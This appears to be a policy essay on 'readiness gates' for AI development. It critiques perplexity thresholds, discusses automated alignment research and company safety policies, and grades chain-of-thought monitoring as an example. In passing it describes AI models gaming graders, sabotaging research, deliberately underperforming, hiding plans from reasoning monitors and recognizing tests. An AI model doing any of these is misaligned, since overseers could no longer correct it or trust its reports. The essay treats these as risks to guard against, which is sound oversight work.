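OpenAI's leaders have proposed something closer to a readiness gate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that on a logarithmic version of the measure, OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects major new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones.

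Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a limit on AI capability until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a working successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. Stanciuc notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed, backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. "Sufficient" is hard to define, and a readiness scale could help.

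### Drop the scales

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's article of the same title, the education technologist Downes (2026) reads the article's principles as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". A company can usually argue that its safeguards are sufficient if nobody has said what would count as insufficient.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects to measuring error per token because companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while the one that splits it into 125 scores 0.8 and looks much more advanced. Developers could fix this particular problem by measuring error per character on an agreed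 set of texts.

A harder problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not the actions that could make it dangerous. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the score can't be used to predict how an AI agent will behave with access to a company's systems. He would test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

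A limit on perplexity would also leave companies free to improve their models in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall. If leading private models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A level of ability that would otherwise arrive in two years would then take up to about four, with a statistical range of 2.7 to 5.7 years for that upper figure.

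These critics have shown that perplexity alone is a poor gate, not that gates are a bad idea. O'Shei explicitly supports requiring developers to demonstrate control before they scale further. Nobody prominent seems to be campaigning against a readiness scale for alignment techniques, perhaps because no established one exists. The best reason to avoid one is that companies might treat a high grade as permission to proceed, just as nuclear weapon factories raised their grades when a milestone came due. A sponsor can reduce this danger by publishing the evidence with the grade.

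### Whether automated research makes old rates useless

Automated research is the main reason an alignment technique might mature much faster than a spacecraft part. Pinpoint landing took 32 years to move up the readiness scale, but thousands of automated researchers working at once might get through the equivalent steps in months.

OpenAI hasn't reached that point. In September 2026 it said that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of the tasks that AI agents successfully completed in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers still handed over very little high-level planning to the agents.

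How much automation helps also depends on whether anyone can check the work. Carlsmith separates three kinds of research:

- *Work with a clear score*, such as making a model do better on a benchmark. This is the easiest kind to check, and much of the work on capabilities is like this.
- *Empirical alignment research*, such as testing whether a monitor catches planted flaws. Researchers can check it as they check ordinary science, by running experiments. Formal methods such as mathematical proof can help too.
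- *Conceptual alignment research*, such as deciding whether an argument about future systems is sound. Often the only check is for people to think about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is any good.

Carlsmith suggests automating empirical alignment research first and using it to build better ways to check the rest. Even a well-meaning AI might learn to satisfy its graders without doing good work, or produce results that nobody knows how to judge. An AI with hidden aims might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith also takes shortages very seriously, including too few examples of good alignment research to train on and too little time, staff or computing power.

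If AI speeds up the rest of the research, testing could become the main delay. Suppose a technique needs two years of development and two years of testing to mature. If AI makes development ten times faster but doesn't affect testing, the total falls from four years to 2.2, less than a twofold speedup. Even instant development would leave two years of testing. Testing time could shrink too, because alignment experiments on software can run much faster than tests of aircraft. The slowest parts are likely to be waiting for a sufficiently capable model and getting people to agree on what the results mean.

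Automation can also bring the deadline closer. If it halves the time a technique needs but cuts the time until the next dangerous model by two thirds, the alignment team is worse off. There is some reason to expect this imbalance, since alignment is hard to measure and Pachocki says current methods improve easily measured abilities faster. But Carlsmith notes that difficulty in checking research will also slow some capabilities work, and companies have a strong commercial reason to solve that problem.

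A sponsor should therefore record how long automated researchers take to move particular techniques from one level to the next, including the time people spend checking the results. It shouldn't apply the old rates to alignment or rely on a general expectation of rapid progress.

### What company policies measure

Most leading AI companies already have conditions for halting the release or development of a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous without new protections. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

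OpenAI's policy, for example, had two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat was "High" and needed safeguards before release. A model that could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat was "Critical" and needed safeguards during development too.

These thresholds describe the model's abilities in some detail, but OpenAI described the safeguards much more loosely, requiring them to be "robust and effective" and to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A readiness gate would specify how fully a safeguard had to be demonstrated, on what kind of model and against what opposition.

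The difference between capability thresholds and readiness gates matters most when evidence is missing. If testers find no dangerous ability, a company that relies only on capability thresholds can go ahead, even if the testers missed one. Under a readiness gate, the company has to stop if it can't show that the safeguard works. That is safer, but it would also hold back many harmless models. It makes sense to use capabilities to decide which models need a safeguard, and readiness to decide whether the safeguard is good enough.

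The policies also dealt mainly with people misusing AI. Nearly all of them covered weapons or cyberattacks, while only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named misalignment or loss of control among the main dangers. Others covered related risks, such as AI that improves itself. A company could therefore have a detailed policy that stated no condition for the failures that alignment techniques are meant to prevent.

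### A usable assessment

An assessor would do better to grade one technique for one purpose than to grade alignment as a whole. The example below grades the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI has used as its main way to check how its models behave outside training. OpenAI avoids training directly on that reasoning so that training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding its plans there.

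| Part of the assessment | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Function | Catch an AI agent that is about to break a rule secretly, in time to stop it |
| Class of models | The company's next model, with stated limits on its abilities and the tools it can use |
| Necessary parts | Reasoning that reveals the plan, a monitor that recognizes it, and a way to block the action |
| Least mature part | Reasoning that reveals the plan, at about level 4 |
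| Difficulty | About 7 on Bilbro's scale for the next model; 8 or 9 for far more capable ones |
| Assessors | Three to five outside experts with access to the unreleased model |
| Fallback | Keep using the previous model, and don't let the new one act unsupervised, even inside the company |

The grades are rough, but the choice of the least mature part has some support. Pachocki gives three reasons why written reasoning is becoming less informative. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A better monitor of written reasoning wouldn't solve the last problem, because it would have nothing to read. Pachocki hopes monitors with direct access to a model's internal computations will help. These would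 give developers a second, partly independent way to monitor models.

A grade given for a named class of models stops applying when a new model falls outside that class. Assessors have to repeat the assessment if the next model is more capable than they allowed for, or if the company gives it new tools. They should also check whether the model recognizes the tests.

The difficulty estimate lets the company compare its schedule for alignment work with its schedule for training. Suppose it expects to finish training the next model in six months, while the remaining work on the monitor will probably take nine and could take eighteen. The company knows before training starts that it will probably need the fallback for at least three months. It can begin the monitoring work earlier, train a less capable model, or accept the delay. Nobody can credibly estimate how long a technique at difficulty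 grade 9 will take, so the company should plan as if it won't be ready.

Outside assessors matter at least as much here as they did in weapon programs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei says Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and has begun working with them. This is better than sending reviewers a finished report, because evaluators inside the company can see failed tests and ask for new ones. To be independent, they would need to be able to publish an unfavorable grade without the company's permission, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result.

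The company has to choose the fallback before it knows the grade. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent a great deal of money on it and rivals may be close behind, so managers will have strong reasons to decide that the gate was too strict. Limiting the model to internal use isn't enough, because an AI agent can do damage on a company's own network. The assessors should therefore finish one review before anyone inside the company uses the model for real work, and a second before its public release. If the technique fails the first review, the company can still test the model in isolation while researchers improve the technique.
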